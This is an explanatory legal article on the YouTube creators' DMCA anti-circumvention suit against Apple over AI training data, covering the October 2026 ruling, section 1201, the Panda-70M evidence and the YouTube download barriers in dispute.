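# The YouTube creators' lawsuit against Apple over AI training: the October 2026 ruling and the anti-circumvention claim behind it

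## The lawsuit, the ruling and the law it rests on

In *Ted Entertainment v. Apple* (No. 3:26-cv-02936-RS), YouTube creators accuse Apple of breaking the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that forbids certain ways of bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. They allege that Apple got past YouTube's technical barriers, downloaded millions of videos and used them to train an AI model that generates video from written descriptions. On 9 October 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal district court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, ruled that the suit can proceed, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026).

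Seeborg denied Apple's request to end the case before either side presented any evidence. He did not find that Apple took any video unlawfully, and no other court has found this either. The creators' claim covers only the way Apple allegedly obtained the video files. In Ted Entertainment's *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2026), they write that they are not suing over ordinary viewing or later copying of public videos. They also left out whether training a model on the files infringed copyright, in part because most YouTube videos have no copyright registration.

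### The parties

Ted Entertainment, a California media company owned by Ethan and Hila Klein, runs the YouTube channels h3h3 Productions and H3 Podcast Highlights. MacRumors' *Apple Sued by Three YouTube Channels* also names the H3 Podcast channel. By its own count, the company has more than 5,800 original videos, over 4 billion views and over 2.6 million subscribers. According to the complaint, the Kleins had earlier helped establish when a reaction video counts as fair use, the doctrine that lets people use copyrighted material without permission for purposes such as criticism.

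The other two plaintiffs make golf videos. Matt Fisher, who lives in California, runs the channel MrShortGame Golf, which has over 500,000 subscribers and includes many instructional videos. Golfholics, a California company, has a channel of the same name with over 130,000 subscribers. Some accounts of the October ruling name only Ted Entertainment and Fisher as plaintiffs. Golfholics was still a plaintiff on 24 August 2026, when the creators' main brief listed it in the caption, so if it left the case, it did so in the last weeks before the ruling.

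All three are suing for themselves and for a nationwide group of YouTube creators whose videos Apple allegedly took. The suit is a proposed class action because no court has yet approved that group as a class.

Apple is the only defendant. Google, which owns YouTube and built the barriers at the center of the dispute, is not a party. "Apple AI Video", the name used in the filings, is the creators' label for the text-to-video model. They connect the model to their channels through Panda-70M, a research dataset that lists about 70 million captioned clips by YouTube address.

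MacRumors reported that the same three channels had already brought similar suits against Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance and Snap. *Apple, Amazon seek dismissal of Ted Entertainment’s DMCA anti-circumvention cases*, a post on the AI copyright litigation site Chat GPT Is Eating the World, lists six suits by Ted Entertainment, including ones against Amazon and OpenAI but not Snap. Together, the two lists give seven defendants, including Apple, all facing much the same DMCA claim. Several judges are therefore considering the same legal argument at about the same time, and each side has been quick to tell its own judge about rulings in the other cases.

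### From the complaint to the ruling

The creators filed their complaint on 3 April 2026. Apple responded on 1 July with its *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss or Strike* (2026) and proposed a hearing for 6 August. If the case survived, Apple wanted the court to strike the creators' request for an order against infringement, because they had pleaded only circumvention.

The creators amended their complaint on 14 July rather than defend the original. The new version kept the same single claim and added detail about YouTube's barriers. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Ted Entertainment v. Apple* describes the amendment as an attempt to strengthen the allegation that those barriers control access to the videos, the point Apple had attacked hardest.

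An amended complaint replaces the original, so Apple had to file a new motion to dismiss. In that motion, filed on 28 July, Apple (2026) argued that the new complaint had the same three defects as the old one and hid them under technical jargon. It asked Seeborg to dismiss the case "with prejudice", which would have barred the creators from fixing the complaint and trying again. The creators replied on 24 August with Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Apple’s Motion to Dismiss* (2026). Five days earlier, a federal judge in Los Angeles had let their parallel suit against Snap go ahead, a decision they could now cite. Apple's motion listed 1 October as the hearing date, and Seeborg ruled on 9 October.

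### What a motion to dismiss tests

A motion to dismiss under Rule 12(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is a defendant's request to end a case because the complaint states no valid claim. The judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, reads them in the light most favorable to the plaintiff, and decides, without weighing evidence, whether they add up to a claim that is "plausible on its face". The Supreme Court set that test in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and repeated it in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the decision the creators cite. The creators also pointed to a 2018 ruling in a Ticketmaster case, in which a California federal court held that a plaintiff who alleges circumvention does not have to meet a higher standard.

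The assumption of truth covers facts, but not legal conclusions or inferences that the facts cannot support. For example, the creators allege that Apple used yt-dlp, a free program that downloads videos from YouTube, and rotated among many internet addresses so that YouTube would not block it. They allege this "on information and belief", the usual phrase for something a plaintiff believes without first-hand knowledge. At this stage the judge still takes such an allegation as true if it is well pleaded. When the creators add that Apple thereby "circumvented" an "access control", they are applying the statute's words to the facts, and the judge decides whether those words fit.

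Apple argued mainly that the law offers no remedy for what the creators describe, rather than that their complaint describes too little. Its brief opens by contending that the DMCA "does not prohibit the conduct to which they object", and Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA* summarized this as a charge that the creators had sued under the wrong part of the statute. Apple accepted the creators' account only for the purposes of the motion and can still dispute any part of it later.

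Much of the dispute concerns how YouTube works internally: which checks run when someone presses play, what the servers refuse to deliver, and to whom. Somebody will eventually have to answer these engineering questions with evidence. For the purposes of the motion, the court had only the creators' description of another company's system, which affects how much weight the October ruling can bear.

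### Section 1201 step by step

Before 1998, US law punished copyright infringement but had no general rule against breaking the technological locks that protected copyrighted works. Congress added one, partly to comply with two new international treaties on copyright. Marybeth Peters, then head of the US Copyright Office, told a House subcommittee in 1997 that the proposed ban was equivalent to a law against breaking and entering. Just as a burglar is guilty of breaking in whatever he does once inside, a person can violate section 1201(a) without infringing anyone's copyright. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Seeborg, confirmed this in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), a case about a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically, holding that Congress had created a new right against circumvention, independent of infringement.

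The ban is a single sentence, section 1201(a)(1)(A): "No person shall circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work" that copyright protects. A technological measure is any technical means, such as encryption or a password check, that limits what people can do with a work. Lawyers call one that controls access to a work an *access control*. The statute defines two of the ban's phrases a few lines further down, and nearly everything in the case depends on those definitions.

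Section 1201(a)(3)(A) defines circumventing a measure as descrambling a scrambled work, decrypting an encrypted one, or otherwise acting to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. "Avoid" and "bypass" are much looser terms than "descramble" and "decrypt", which describe operations on the work itself and leave little room for doubt. In everyday English, someone who finds the front door locked and walks round to an open back door has avoided the lock without doing anything to it.

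Under section 1201(a)(3)(B), a measure "effectively controls access" to a work if, "in the ordinary course of its operation", it requires someone to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password is information, and the decryption inside a DVD player is a process. The Ninth Circuit explained in *MDY* that "effectively" does not require the measure to be strong or proof against circumvention, only to provide some degree of control. A law that protected only measures nobody could circumvent would serve no purpose, because it would never apply to an actual circumvention.

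Both definitions refer to the authority of the copyright owner, but the barriers protecting the creators' videos belong to YouTube. The complaint addresses this by alleging that creators who upload a video authorize and instruct YouTube to protect it. The word "access" raises a harder problem because Congress did not define it. The text of the statute does not settle whether it means being able to watch a video in a browser or the fuller access of someone who holds the complete file and can copy it or feed it to a computer program.

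Section 1201(b) covers a different kind of measure, the *copy control*, which limits copying or other uses of a work that someone has already reached. Apple's filings call it a "use control". Congress treated the two kinds differently. Nobody may make, sell or otherwise deal in tools for defeating either of them. The act of defeating one is unlawful only if it is an access control, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb explains in *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026), a note on a related case about music. That leaves one of four combinations outside the ban:

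| | Access control | Copy control |
|---|---|---|
| Defeating the measure | Unlawful: section 1201(a)(1) | Not unlawful under section 1201 |
| Dealing in tools that defeat it | Unlawful: section 1201(a)(2) | Unlawful: section 1201(b)(1) |

Congress left this gap deliberately. Apple, citing a 1998 Copyright Office summary, says the purpose was to preserve a balance between authors' rights and the public's interests. Some copying is lawful, such as fair use, and anyone who breaks a copy control to copy unlawfully can already be sued for infringement.

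Two e-books show the difference. The first opens only with a password, which the publisher sends to paying customers. A reader who cracks the password violates section 1201(a), even if she copies nothing. The second opens for anyone, but the publisher has disabled printing. A reader does not violate section 1201 just by turning printing back on. The publisher can sue her for infringement if she prints and sells a hundred copies, and under section 1201(b) if she sells a program that unlocks printing.

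The creators' claim falls entirely in the table's top left cell. They do not accuse Apple of dealing in circumvention tools, and they have not sued for copyright infringement. If YouTube's barriers are only copy controls, Apple wins even if it did everything the creators describe.

A YouTube video doesn't fit either e-book example neatly. Anyone can watch a public video without a password, much like the book that opens freely. But the creators allege that YouTube's player must pass a series of hidden checks before the servers will send any of the video, and that nobody can get the complete file by ordinary means. A closer comparison would be a book that anyone can read for free, but only in the publisher's app, which fetches each page with a code the reader never sees. In *Disney Enterprises v. VidAngel* (2017), a case about the encryption on film discs, the Ninth Circuit observed that nothing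 in the statute prevents a single measure from being both an access control and a copy control.

Congress wrote some exemptions into the statute, and every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant others where the ban would hinder people's lawful use of copyrighted works. One of the Librarian's exemptions lets documentary filmmakers break the protection on a film to take short excerpts for comment or criticism. The creators say that no exemption covers the mass downloading of YouTube videos for commercial use, and that Apple has never sought one.

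### The three questions in dispute

Apple raised three objections in its motion, each based on particular words in section 1201(a). The creators answered each objection, leaving the court with three questions.

**Do YouTube's measures control access to the videos?** Apple argues that the creators gave the public access by posting the videos, so any remaining barrier can restrict only what people do afterward, such as downloading. Ted Entertainment answered that permission to watch a video in YouTube's player does not include permission to access the underlying file, and that the barriers also restrict access to the player itself.

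**Do the measures operate in the ordinary course?** Ordinary viewers don't have to type anything in or notice the measures, and some of the barriers appear only when YouTube suspects a bot. Apple argued that the measures therefore do not "require" anything of the public in the statute's sense. The creators say it is enough that the viewer's browser has to supply the right information, even if the viewer doesn't know it.

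**Did Apple circumvent the measures?** Apple argued that, by the creators' own account, it either went straight to the addresses where the files are stored or sent requests that YouTube's servers accepted as valid. It said that neither ignoring a barrier nor complying with it counts as circumvention. The creators replied that Apple got its requests accepted by deceit, using software that made them look as if they came from an ordinary viewer.

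Apple could defeat the claim by winning on any one of these three questions. But the creators allege five separate measures, describe each as an access control, and contend that getting past any one of them is enough. On that theory, the claim survives if at least one measure passes all three tests.

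## The evidence that Apple used the creators' videos

Even if YouTube's barriers count as access controls, the claim fails unless Apple got past them to reach the creators' videos. The creators infer that it did from two research papers and Panda-70M, a public list of YouTube addresses. They cite no server logs, internal Apple documents or witnesses. In the April complaint, Ted Entertainment and the two golf channels reasoned that Apple's researchers trained a video model on Panda-70M and that Panda-70M contains no video, so Apple must have downloaded the listed videos from YouTube. They added that nobody could download so many without defeating the barriers. Anyone can check the first two steps against published documents, but the other two are mostly inference.

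### What Apple's researchers published

*STIV* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, December 2024) describes a model that generates short videos from a written description, with or without a still picture as the first frame. Two of the paper's sixteen authors were at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the complaint counts the other fourteen as Apple employees. The largest version of the model has 8.7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

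The researchers add random noise to videos and train the model to remove it. The finished model starts from pure noise and gradually turns it into a video that fits the description. If the user supplies a picture, the software replaces the noisy first frame with it. The model scored 83.1 on VBench, an automated test of video generators, ahead of the commercial systems Kling, Pika and Gen-3. The version of *STIV* presented at a computer vision conference in October 2025 extended the model to sharper videos of more than 200 frames (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

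The creators rely on one sentence about training data. They quote it as "our data sources include Panda-70M", but the original goes on: "and an internally curated high-quality dataset of 42M videos". From the two sources together, the team prepared more than 90 million captioned clips. They give the following information about which data trained which stage:

| Stage | Training data named by Lin and colleagues |
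|---|---|
| Image model, used as the starting point | Apple's internal image datasets |
| Main training on video | "Internal video datasets", with no breakdown by source |
| Tests of data filtering, on a 600-million-parameter model | Panda-30M and Panda-10M, subsets that Apple made from Panda-70M |
| Fine-tuning | 20,000 videos selected from Panda-70M |

It is unclear how much of Panda-70M went into the main training, but the amount of data used suggests that the "internal video datasets" included more than Apple's own 42 million videos. The team trained for 400,000 steps of 1,024 examples each, or about 410 million examples, and described this as roughly 5.5 passes through the data. One pass was therefore about 74 million examples. This is not conclusive, because Apple could have cut each internal video into several clips.

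The evidence is much clearer for the fine-tuning, which used videos from Panda-70M. Fine-tuning raised the large model's VBench score from 81.2 to 82.8, and an added step that smooths motion brought it to 83.1, the score that the researchers advertise.

Lin and colleagues describe how they processed the video files but not how they obtained any of them. One program finds the cuts between scenes, others score each clip for qualities such as motion, clarity and visual appeal, and a language model that can process video writes new captions. These steps require the images themselves, so the team must have had the actual video, though this does not show who downloaded it.

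Apple's researchers had to have a clip before they could score it and filter it out. The creators are suing over how Apple obtained the files, so a video that Apple downloaded and then discarded would support their claim just as much as one it used for training.

### How Snap built Panda-70M

Panda-70M comes from researchers at two universities and Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Video generators learn from clips paired with descriptions, and good descriptions are scarce because someone has to watch each video to write one. In *Panda-70M*, Chen, Chao and colleagues (2024) set out to produce such descriptions automatically.

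They started with 3.8 million long, high-resolution videos from HD-VILA-100M, a 2022 collection of YouTube clips paired with automatic speech transcripts. Transcripts often fail to describe what is on screen; for example, a person demonstrating a golf swing may be talking about last week's tournament.

The team first used software to cut each video wherever the scene appeared to change, then rejoin neighboring pieces that looked alike, so that each clip showed one continuous subject without being too short. This produced 70.8 million clips averaging 8.5 seconds, for a total of nearly 167,000 hours.

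The captions came from other AI models. The researchers tried 31 captioning models and kept eight, which worked from different combinations of the video, single frames, the title, the description and the subtitles. In a test, no single model wrote a good caption for more than 31% of the videos, but at least one model in the pool did for 84.7% of them. Human annotators then picked the best caption for each of 100,000 videos, and the team used their choices to train another model, which picked the captions for the rest.

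Chen and colleagues write that the dataset is mostly speech-heavy material, including news, television shows and instructional videos. Podcast highlights and golf lessons fit that description.

The download page for the *Panda-70M* dataset (Chen, Siarohin and colleagues, 2024) lists 3,779,763 source videos and 70,723,513 clips. The complaint gives about the same number of clips but only 3,098,462 source videos, and the creators do not explain the difference. The claim would be much the same with either number.

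### A list of addresses

Snap's researchers needed the video files to cut and caption them, but the tables they published don't include the videos. Each entry gives a YouTube video's address, the clip's start and end times, and a caption. One entry, for example, points to part of a home-decorating video and describes a garden of potted cacti and other succulents.

According to Snap Research's *Panda-70M*, the full training list is a 2.73-gigabyte download. The videos, which are not included, take up about 36 terabytes, some 13,000 times as much. The page offers separate code for fetching them. Under the instructions in Snap Research's *dataset dataloading*, users install a program called video2dataset and run it on the tables. LAION, a nonprofit that builds open datasets for AI research, says in *VIDEO2DATASET* that the program takes a table of links and downloads the videos, using yt-dlp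 for any it cannot request directly. Zhu, who posted a separate script for downloading Panda-70M, also used yt-dlp.

In its July motion, Apple compared the dataset to a map and argued that, on the creators' own account, it simply went to the listed locations "without decrypting or descrambling anything at all". Panda-70M lists the browser addresses of the pages where people watch the videos, not the addresses where YouTube stores the video files. Apple's description would be fair if the listed addresses led straight to the files, but then an ordinary download would work and Zhu's script would not need yt-dlp.

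### The creators' videos on the list

Ted Entertainment counts 438 of its videos in Panda-70M: 155 from h3h3 Productions and 283 from H3 Podcast Highlights. That is about 8% of its videos. Matt Fisher's channel has eight videos in the dataset and Golfholics has 62. AppleInsider reported the same totals when the creators sued.

Together, the three plaintiffs have 508 videos on the list, about one in every 7,400. These counts are among the most reliable facts in the complaint because the tables are public and Apple can search them for the same channels. Snap offers to remove samples on request, but this would not affect copies others had already downloaded.

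A video's presence on the list does not prove that Apple downloaded it. Lin and colleagues do not identify individual videos or say whether they obtained everything on the list. Their cleaned-up subset, Panda-30M, has fewer than half as many clips as Panda-70M. If Apple obtained only part of Panda-70M, it may not have obtained all 508 videos. This matters most for Fisher, who has only eight of them.

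If Apple obtained the whole set, it had all 508 videos, regardless of what it later discarded. It probably trained on some of them too. A source video in Panda-70M yields about 19 clips on average, so even Fisher's eight videos would account for roughly 150 clips, and a filter that kept two in five would be unlikely to reject them all. This estimate is rough because Apple's filters favored certain kinds of footage. For example, a clip of a golfer standing still over a putt may score poorly for motion.

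### How Apple allegedly downloaded the files

The creators have no document from Apple to support their remaining allegations. They allege on information and belief that Apple used yt-dlp or a similar program to find the hidden addresses of the video files. They also allege that Apple rotated its internet addresses by running the downloads on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that can be created in large numbers. According to Apple's motion, the creators kept these allegations in their amended complaint. The creators add that any automated download on this scale would have had to get past YouTube's other barriers.

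The allegation about yt-dlp is a reasonable guess. It is a standard tool, and Snap's own instructions rely on video2dataset, which uses yt-dlp. The creators did not make this connection in April. A research team that followed the instructions would probably have used yt-dlp without choosing it. But this is only evidence of what people usually do with Panda-70M, and Apple's engineers could have written their own software.

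The creators base the allegation about rotating addresses on scale, arguing that the number of videos "makes any alternative explanation implausible". At one video a minute, a single computer would need more than seven years to fetch every source video in Panda-70M, so whoever downloaded the full set almost certainly used many machines at once. But separate machines often have separate internet addresses anyway, and LAION designed video2dataset to spread its work across machines to save time. Scale alone therefore cannot distinguish a scheme to escape YouTube's blocks from an ordinary large download.

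The creators also allege that Apple scraped YouTube independently to build its own datasets, but they offer little to support this. Lin and colleagues do not say where their 42 million internal videos came from. Apple may have taken them from YouTube, licensed them or filmed some of them itself. AppleInsider noted that Apple sought licensing deals in 2023 with publishers including Condé Nast and NBC News, but that does not show where these videos came from.

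### What discovery could change

In discovery, each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The most awkward finding for the creators would be that Apple got the files from someone else. Snap and any other laboratory that trained on the full dataset must have had copies. Thirty-six terabytes fits on a few hard drives, so passing on a copy would not be difficult. Ted Entertainment acknowledged the possibility in April, when it listed "third-party data purchases" among the subjects it expected discovery to cover.

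The plaintiffs say they uploaded the videos at issue only to YouTube, so even a secondhand copy must originally have been taken from there. But section 1201(a)(1) forbids the act of circumvention, and a company that accepts a hard drive of videos has not obviously circumvented anything. The creators tried to guard against this problem by alleging that Apple acted "directly and through agents, contractors, and affiliates". That wording would cover a contractor Apple hired to download the videos, but it fits much less well if Apple bought or borrowed an existing copy.

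It still seems most likely that Apple downloaded the videos directly. Snap released the list and the code publicly, and Apple had more than enough computing power to run the code, since it could train an 8.7-billion-parameter model. No public evidence suggests that Snap or anyone else gave Apple a copy of the videos.

Apple's records should settle most of this. Download scripts and cloud-computing bills could show who fetched the files, which program they used and how many IP addresses were involved. Lin and colleagues thank one person specifically "for data" in their acknowledgments, and that person would be an obvious one to question. Google's server logs might also show the downloads, if they go back far enough. Discovery could also turn up an agreement between Apple and Google, although the creators allege that neither they nor YouTube consented to the downloads.

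### "Apple AI Video"

The creators describe STIV, which they call "Apple AI Video", as part of a plan to sell a text-to-video product and say it is "not a research tool". Apple's STIV paper reads like research. It compares training methods at length and presents the result as a recipe for other researchers to build on.

Neither the creators nor AppleInsider, in its report on the suit, names any Apple product that uses STIV. Apple's researchers have since released another video model, STARFlow-V, which, according to Heise's *Apple takes a different approach to video AI*, uses a technique other than diffusion, which is common in video generation. Apple may have used STIV, or what it learned from it, in products or internal tools that it has not described publicly, but no available evidence shows this.

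The creators could win without linking the model to a product, because the ban on circumvention applies regardless of what someone later does with the files. A commercial use would matter more under Snap's terms, which allow only non-commercial research with Panda-70M. But complying with those terms would not give Apple permission to take the videos because, as the creators point out, Snap did not own them and had no rights in them to grant.

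## How YouTube delivers a video and the five measures at issue

The court had only the creators' description of how YouTube works. The creators' lawyers divided the system into five measures, and a Google engineer might divide it differently. In their suit against ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, the same plaintiffs first described streaming-only delivery and usage limits in general terms. They named five separate measures only after ByteDance moved to dismiss, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Video creator Ted Entertainment now alleges YouTube videos have not just 1* (2026).

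### From click to playback

When someone clicks on one of Matt Fisher's putting lessons, the browser opens a web page at the *page address*, which anyone can see, copy and share. Panda-70M lists page addresses. YouTube also sends the browser player software along with the page.

YouTube keeps the video itself on its servers at a second address, the *file address*, which the viewer never sees. The player receives that address in scrambled form, runs a routine to unscramble it, and uses it to request the video.

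The player requests a video one short segment at a time. It plays each segment, discards it and requests the next, and each request needs its own authorization. The viewer sees an unbroken video. The creators say in the amended complaint, which Ted Entertainment quotes in its August brief, that the viewer's device never holds "the assembled work in a form the viewer can locate, open, copy, or export".

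Apple does not deny any of this for the purposes of its motion, but considers it irrelevant. Its lawyers compare the segments to the pages of a book, which are also seen one at a time, and to a song that takes four minutes to play on the radio. The two sides nearly agree on the facts here. Someone who watches the whole lesson receives all of it in order, but ordinary viewing does not leave a complete file.

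Subscribers to YouTube's paid Premium plan can download videos for offline viewing, but only inside YouTube's app. In the April complaint, Ted Entertainment says that subscribers cannot move these downloads to another device and can watch them offline only for a limited time. Apple points to an allegation the creators added in July, that YouTube encrypts the video itself when a user downloads it into the app. The creators do not allege this about videos streamed in a browser, and they do not say that Apple used Premium downloads.

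### Three checks on every viewing

According to the creators, three of the five measures operate whenever anyone plays a video. Apple's lawyers call these three "Playback Connectors", a name that suggests they enable playback rather than restrict access.

**The rolling cipher** is YouTube's changing encryption of the file address. The April complaint describes it in two ways. In the first, YouTube encrypts the address, and the player has to decrypt it to locate the file. In the second, YouTube sends the player a scrambled signature, a code that the player must convert correctly before the server will release the file. Someone who learned the address another way could bypass the cipher under the first description, but would still need the converted code under the second. Apple's argument depends on the first description. In August the creators leaned toward the second, writing that the player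 uses its routine "to authenticate requests".

The cipher is called "rolling" because YouTube changes the algorithm from time to time, so a program that imitates the player must be updated to match. But the unscrambling routine is not kept from the public. By the creators' own account, YouTube sends it to the viewer's browser as part of the player, which does the conversion without the user noticing. The cipher therefore blocks other software that requests the file without doing the conversion, but it does not restrict which people may watch.

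**Proof-of-origin tokens** serve a similar purpose more directly. The player generates a code during playback and attaches it to its requests for video data, and YouTube's servers check the code before sending anything. A valid token is supposed to show that the request came from an authorized player. The creators say that only YouTube's official player generates these tokens, so outside software has to extract, copy or imitate them. Apple cites a passage in the amended complaint about reusing credentials that YouTube's own system generates, and concludes that the tokens were genuine. Both accounts could be true of different programs, since some might reuse a real token outside its original session and others might forge one. Nobody has yet shown which kind of program Apple used, if it used either.

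The creators have also given two accounts of what happens when a token is missing or false. In August they wrote that a user without one cannot stream at all, but in April they had written that YouTube's servers deny such requests or "degrade" them. They did not explain "degrade", but it presumably means slower delivery or a poorer picture, and the user would still get the video. If YouTube only degrades some of these requests, the tokens are a weaker barrier than the August brief suggests.

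**Short-lived, session-bound addresses** limit how long a request will work and where it can come from. Once the player has a valid file address, the creators say, YouTube issues a temporary link that contains an expiry time and details identifying the player and the viewing session. YouTube cryptographically signs the link by adding a code computed from the link's contents with a secret key. If someone changes the expiry time without the key, the code no longer matches the link. The server will not deliver the file after the link expires or the session ends.

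An ordinary viewer who returns the next day gets a new link just by reopening the page. An automated program must also get new links, and the creators allege that such programs do so continuously, "at machine speed". Apple answers that a renewed link is valid and works as YouTube designed it to.

### Two checks that depend on behavior

Most viewers will never encounter the remaining two measures, which Apple's lawyers call "Automation Detectors".

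**Blocking and rate limits** apply to IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. YouTube monitors how many requests come from each address and how often. When the number passes a threshold, which the creators do not specify, YouTube may slow the requests, deny them or block the address. The creators present this as a second line of defense that should hinder a program trying to download thousands of videos, even if it can produce a valid request for one.

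An IP address does not reliably identify one person, though, because a family or office may share an address and a single user can switch between several. Apple notes that, according to the amended complaint, a user YouTube has blocked can return from a different address and watch as before. The creators allege that Apple exploited this by rotating addresses.

**CAPTCHA challenges** are tests that should be easy for a person and hard for a program, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus. YouTube may present one when traffic looks automated. Until someone completes it, the browser or program that made the request cannot get the data it needs to retrieve the file. In the amended complaint, the creators say YouTube "typically" demands a CAPTCHA in these circumstances, which Apple's lawyers read as meaning sometimes but not always. The creators allege that Apple spread its requests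 over so many machines that it avoided the tests or kept them from stopping the downloads. They do not claim that Apple solved any of the tests.

The table sets out all five measures as the creators describe them. Apple disputes what several of the entries amount to.

| Measure | What it checks | When it acts | Does every viewer meet it? | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling cipher | Whether the requesting software can unscramble the file address or signature | When a video is about to play | Yes, without noticing | The server does not deliver the file |
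| Proof-of-origin token | Whether the request comes from an authorized player | With requests for video data | Yes, without noticing | The server denies the request or degrades delivery |
| Short-lived address | Whether the link is current and belongs to this session and player | Throughout a session, until the link expires | Yes, without noticing | The server does not deliver; the player needs a new link |
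| Blocking and rate limits | How many requests come from one IP address, and how fast | When requests pass a threshold | YouTube monitors everyone but restricts only heavy or abnormal use | YouTube slows, denies or blocks requests from that address |
| CAPTCHA | Whether a human is present | When traffic looks automated | No | No further data until someone completes the test |

The measures overlap, so a program that solved the cipher would still need a current link and a token, and it could lose access if it sent requests too quickly from one IP address.

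### Do the files lie open?

The most important factual dispute is whether someone can bypass the player and get the video file directly. Apple says the files are unencrypted and stored at "static", publicly accessible addresses, where anyone with an internet connection can fetch them. It argues that YouTube's measures control only how the player reaches them. Ted Entertainment replies that the file address is the only route to a video on YouTube's servers and that nobody can use it without passing YouTube's checks.

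Apple and the creators seem to agree that the video file itself is not encrypted. The creators answered Apple on this point by saying that a lock on a door controls access to what is in the room, even if nobody has locked up the contents. It would be odd for them to argue that the file doesn't need to be encrypted if they could simply say that YouTube encrypts the files it streams.

The two sides do disagree about whether access to the files is restricted. A fixed address is not enough for Apple's argument, because a file can stay in the same place for years while the server releases it only to requests with the right credentials. The files would be open in the sense Apple needs only if the server sent them to anyone who requested that address, without a converted signature, a token or a current link.

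Apple bases this reading mainly on the creators' own words. They wrote that YouTube issues temporary links "after a valid media URL is generated", and Apple infers that a permanent, working address exists underneath the temporary ones. But in the April version the sentence begins with "even", so the creators are alleging that YouTube restricts access with expiring links even after the player has a valid address. In the next paragraph, the creators add that an automated system "cannot rely on a static link". Together, the passages describe an address that is not enough by itself. Apple also cites the allegation that its software made valid requests outside YouTube's player. But according to the creators, that software had already reproduced the player's unscrambling routine, so the allegation is little evidence of what an unaided request would achieve.

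Snap's choice to list page addresses in Panda-70M supports the creators' position but doesn't prove it. If permanent, open file addresses existed, publishing those would have been simpler. However, software may need to find the hidden address only once, after which the address works for anyone. Google's engineers could quickly confirm or rule this out because they know how their servers handle requests without the proper credentials.

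The parties have a similar but smaller dispute about IP blocking. In April the creators wrote that YouTube can block an IP address from its "servers", which would include those that hold the files. In the amended complaint, as Apple quotes it, they wrote that YouTube blocks an IP address from "the YouTube platform". Apple argues that they have therefore not alleged any block on the file addresses. The difference in wording may just be loose drafting, but if the blocks cover only the website, a program that fetched files directly could have avoided them without rotating IP addresses.

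### The system in 2024

YouTube's current protections may not be the ones Apple faced. Snap's researchers posted their paper on Panda-70M on 29 February 2024, and Apple's researchers posted theirs on 10 December. If Apple used the public list to collect the videos for that model, it did so in the roughly nine months between those dates. The creators describe the five measures in the present tense, and the April complaint does not give a date when YouTube introduced any of them. It alleges only that YouTube applied its protections automatically when each video was uploaded.

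YouTube changes its cipher periodically, so it may well have changed other defenses too. The creators will need evidence of which measures were running in 2024, whether they covered every kind of player, and how strictly the servers enforced them. This evidence matters most for the tokens, because a measure that YouTube was still testing, or applied to only some requests, would be hard to present as a condition of watching any video.

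Court rulings do not establish how each measure works. In the Snap case, Judge André Birotte wrote that YouTube's system "performs background authentication and authorization processes before granting access to a video", a line Ted Entertainment quotes to Seeborg. Birotte was ruling on a motion to dismiss and was describing what the creators had alleged rather than making a finding about YouTube's system. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that the judge in that case found it plausible that ByteDance had circumvented "at least some" of YouTube's protections, which also leaves open how each one works.

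Record companies sued Uncharted Labs, which runs the AI music generator Udio, over the rolling cipher. In April 2026, a federal judge in New York let the claim proceed but said that the exact nature of YouTube's restrictions would have to await a fuller record, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2026).

### YouTube's terms and its chief executive's remarks

YouTube also restricts downloading by contract. Its terms of service, which Ted Entertainment quotes in the April complaint, forbid users to "access, reproduce, download, distribute" or otherwise use any content on the service unless the service expressly authorizes it, as with watching in the player, or they have prior written permission from YouTube and, where applicable, the rights holders. The creators say the terms also expressly prohibit scraping and bulk extraction.

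Both sides rely on another part of the terms, the license that creators grant when they upload a video. It lets other users access the video through YouTube, and Apple cites this as proof that the creators opened their work to everyone. The creators point out that the same license gives users no right to make use of the content "independent of the Service". That limit counts against the idea that Apple had permission to collect the files, but it does not show that anything stopped Apple from doing so, because a contract term is not a technological measure. The creators say that YouTube's measures enforce the terms, but they still have to prove what the measures do.

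Bloomberg interviewed Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, in April 2024, after reports that OpenAI might have used YouTube videos to train its video generator, Sora. Mohan said that creators who upload their work expect YouTube's terms to hold, and that downloading transcripts or "video bits" is "a clear violation" of them. Bloomberg worded its headline conditionally, writing that training Sora on YouTube's videos would break the rules.

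The interview appeared eight months before Apple's researchers published their paper, so YouTube's objection to this kind of collection was already public. But Mohan was talking about OpenAI, and in the remarks the creators quote, he discussed YouTube's rules and did not mention ciphers, tokens or blocked addresses. The remarks help the creators show that YouTube had not consented to mass downloading, but not that its technology impeded the downloading.

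## Whether YouTube's measures control access or only copying

The creators say all five of YouTube's measures make it harder to save a video, yet someone using an ordinary browser can usually watch one without noticing any of them. Apple argues that such measures control copying rather than access. If Apple is right, section 1201 does not forbid getting past them, and the creators have no claim left. Other companies have made the same argument in suits over YouTube videos, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Apple, now represented by Dale Cendali, asks court to dismiss DMCA claim* (2026).

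### Apple's argument

Apple builds its argument almost entirely from the creators' own allegations. It has four premises:

1. The creators gave everyone access to their videos by posting them publicly on YouTube.
2. A video and the file that stores it are the same work, so anyone who can watch the video already has access to the work.
3. YouTube's measures restrict only what people do with a work they can already reach, chiefly downloading it.
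4. Section 1201(b) governs restrictions of that kind, and it does not forbid anyone to get past them.

To support its claim that the public has access, Apple quotes the creators' statements that anyone may view a public video and that YouTube grants the public "one narrow form of access" to each work. MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Lawsuit Filed by Three YouTube Channels* (2026) quotes the summary in Apple's first motion: "No password. No payment. No lock. No key." In the second motion, Apple's lawyers dropped "No payment" and put "No encryption" first. They use the same point to distinguish YouTube from DVDs.

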